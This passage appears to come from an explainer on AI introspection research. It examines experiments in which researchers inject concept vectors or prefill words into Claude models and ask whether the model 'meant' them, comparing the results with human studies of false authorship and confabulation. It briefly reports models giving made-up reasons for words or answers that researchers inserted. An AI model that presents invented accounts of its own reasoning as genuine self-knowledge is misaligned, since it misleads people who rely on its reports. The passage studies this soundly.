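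H(0.4) − ½[H(0.6) + H(0.2)] ≈ 0.12 bits

Here *H(p)* is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability *p*, and 0.4 is the overall acceptance rate. This is a small amount of information, but the transcript contains none of it.

Singh and colleagues object that a language model uses its activations for everything it does. When it classifies a film review as positive or negative, it computes the answer from its internal representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. Reporting a state that researchers have altered may involve the same kind of processing, even though the task looks special to an observer who can't see the activations.

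They require a second-order process, meaning a computation that takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. They base this requirement on human confidence. Two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, and interfering with prefrontal regions of the brain can impair confidence judgements without impairing performance. In a language model, they would look for a similar separation between what the model does and what it reports about it, or for an intervention that disrupts only the report.

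Lindsey's layer results look a little like such a separation, since naming a word and accepting it were sensitive to different layers. But separate machinery isn't necessarily second-order. Attention heads that check whether "yellow" goes with "banana" are checking a fact about bananas, yet they may also be separate from the heads that choose the next word.

More convincing evidence would come from an intervention that changed whether the model said it had meant "bread" without changing the probability it gave the word before the reply or its judgement of whether "bread" suits the sentence when someone else suggests it. That would suggest a process concerned with the model's own intention.

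Singh and colleagues experimented with injected thoughts, not prefilled words, but this part of their argument would apply to both. They accept that their standard reflects one family of views. Some philosophers hold that people learn about their own minds by inference, much as they learn about other people's. On that view, inferring what one meant from how well a remark fits could count as self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues reply that this weaker notion is easy to satisfy and isn't what makes claims about introspective models interesting.

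### The same skill applied to other people

A sceptic might accept that the model checks its earlier processing and finds a mismatch with "bread", but deny that this is introspection, because a model needs the same skill to predict text by other people. On internet forums, people post in the wrong thread or a cat walks across the keyboard, and an apology or explanation often follows. A model that has learned to predict such text should predict a disavowal after an out-of-place remark, whoever made it.

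The argument doesn't require the model to recompute an expectation, because the model may look up one it formed earlier. If the injection changes this expectation, the model no longer predicts an apology. The model never has to represent the expectation as its own thought, or even treat the assistant as itself.

This is a good explanation of why a model would have the ability without any training in introspection. It also weakens the point that the question is an everyday one. "Did you mean to say that?" has familiar answers in human conversation, and a model could give them for any speaker.

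As a control, researchers could write a dialogue between two people, Maria and Tom, in which Tom reads out the sentence about the clock, Maria answers "bread", and Tom asks whether she meant it. They would inject the bread vector into the sentence as before and let the model write Maria's reply. If Maria said she meant "bread" as often as the assistant does, the effect would not depend on the model's view of itself. A much larger effect for the assistant would suggest that the model treats the assistant's words differently from a character's. Lindsey lists as open the closely related question of how far models tie internal states to the assistant in particular, rather than to the user or anyone else in a transcript.

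*Missing the Subject*, by the philosopher Daria Zakharova, focuses on whose state a self-report describes. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry or merely bored, but it makes no sense for someone who feels hunger to wonder whether the hunger is theirs. Many philosophers treat this immunity to misidentification as a mark of introspection. Zakharova argues that language models lack this immunity because their self-reports rest on public text that would support the same judgement about any other system.

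That argument is aimed at the temperature task and fits it well. It fits the injected runs less well, because there the answer changes even though the public text stays the same. The model might still be misidentifying something about the user's topic as its own intention, since the bread component is on the user's sentence.

Zakharova also argues that a model lacks a lasting subject that could introspect, because only a written record connects one step of a conversation to the next. The injected runs are an exception, because the cache carries forward something the record doesn't contain, but the cache and the record differ only because the experimenter interfered.

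### When people think they meant it

People, like language models, can mistake someone else's act for their own. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people feel they willed an act when they thought about it just beforehand, the thought matched the act, and nothing else seemed to have caused it. They call these conditions priority, consistency and exclusivity.

In their experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* also describes, a participant and a confederate of the researchers rested their fingers on a small board on top of a computer mouse. The participant heard the name of an object on the screen, and the confederate forced the pointer to stop on that object. When the thought of the object came just before the pointer stopped, participants could come to believe that they had stopped it intentionally.

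The three conditions correspond closely to features of the "bread" experiment.

| Condition | For people | For Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The thought comes shortly before the act | Injecting the concept before the reply reduces apologies, while injecting it afterwards has no similar effect |
| Consistency | The thought matches the act | The matching concept works better than a random one |
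| Exclusivity | No other cause is apparent | The question doesn't mention that someone else could have written the word |

Lindsey didn't vary the last of these. But in the later tests of harmless preferences, warning Opus 4.5 about prefills made it detect more of them, as one would expect if a model is less likely to judge a reply to be its own when something else could have caused it.

Nahmias (2005) summarises Wegner's view as saying that the experience of causing an action comes from an unconscious inference based on the three conditions. If this is right, people run a consistency check instead of observing their intention at work. The "bread" result could then show that a model does the same as people, but that wouldn't make the model introspective in Singh and colleagues' sense. People's sense of having meant something often wouldn't be introspective either.

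The two cases differ in several ways. Some critics argue that the participants correctly felt they had contributed to a joint movement, because their hands were on the board. Claude contributed nothing to the choice of "bread". Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2004) partly addressed this concern with a task in which either the participant or the computer could have stopped a moving square. Participants claimed more authorship when the researchers had primed the position where the square stopped.

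The thoughts were also planted differently. Participants heard a word that anyone in their place could have heard, so the closest equivalent for a model would be a mention of bread in the text rather than an injected concept.

Timing may also work differently in language models. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that the thought must come within roughly 3 to 30 seconds of the act. The lower figure comes from how quickly attention tends to wander, and the upper one from how long people can hold a thought in mind without rehearsing it. A language model can attend to a token thousands of positions back, so it has no obvious equivalent of this window. Researchers could look for one by adding unrelated text between the injected sentence and the reply.

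In a study by Johansson and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice most of the swaps and gave reasons for their supposed choice, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. This resembles a prefill more closely than the shared mouse does, because the experimenter replaced the participant's answer with another.

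But these people had made a real choice, and they accepted the substitute without any intervention on their thoughts, whereas Claude usually disowns "bread" until the concept is injected. A clock and bread also differ much more than two faces do. A closer match is Opus 4.5 explaining why "its" first answer had favoured open-plan offices, when researchers had inserted that answer. The human result is also a reason to interpret such acceptances cautiously, because someone can have made a choice, and presumably have some memory of it, and still fail to use that memory when asked.

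The best-known human counterpart to Opus 4.1's explanation for saying "bread" comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When asked why, they hardly ever mentioned the word pair and instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand. Outside observers' guesses about which word pairs would influence which answers agreed closely with the participants' own, but neither matched the real effects. The participants seemed to be using general ideas about what influences people, which the observers shared.

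Researchers could add the same comparison to the "bread" experiment by asking another model why an assistant might have produced the word. If the other model gave similar reasons, Opus 4.1's explanation was probably based on what is generally plausible.

Even if a model invents its reason for saying a word, its claim to have meant the word could still depend on an earlier internal state. People can know what they intended without knowing what caused the intention, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants were right that they had named Tide even though they didn't know what had prompted them to.

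Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, draw on Nisbett and Wilson to explain how models report injected thoughts. Large Qwen and Llama models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to people who detect something odd in their own processing and then make up the details.

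This comparison fits the reason Opus 4.1 gives for saying "bread" better than it fits the model's judgment about whether it meant to say it. That judgment depends on which concept the researcher injected, even if the model couldn't have named the concept.
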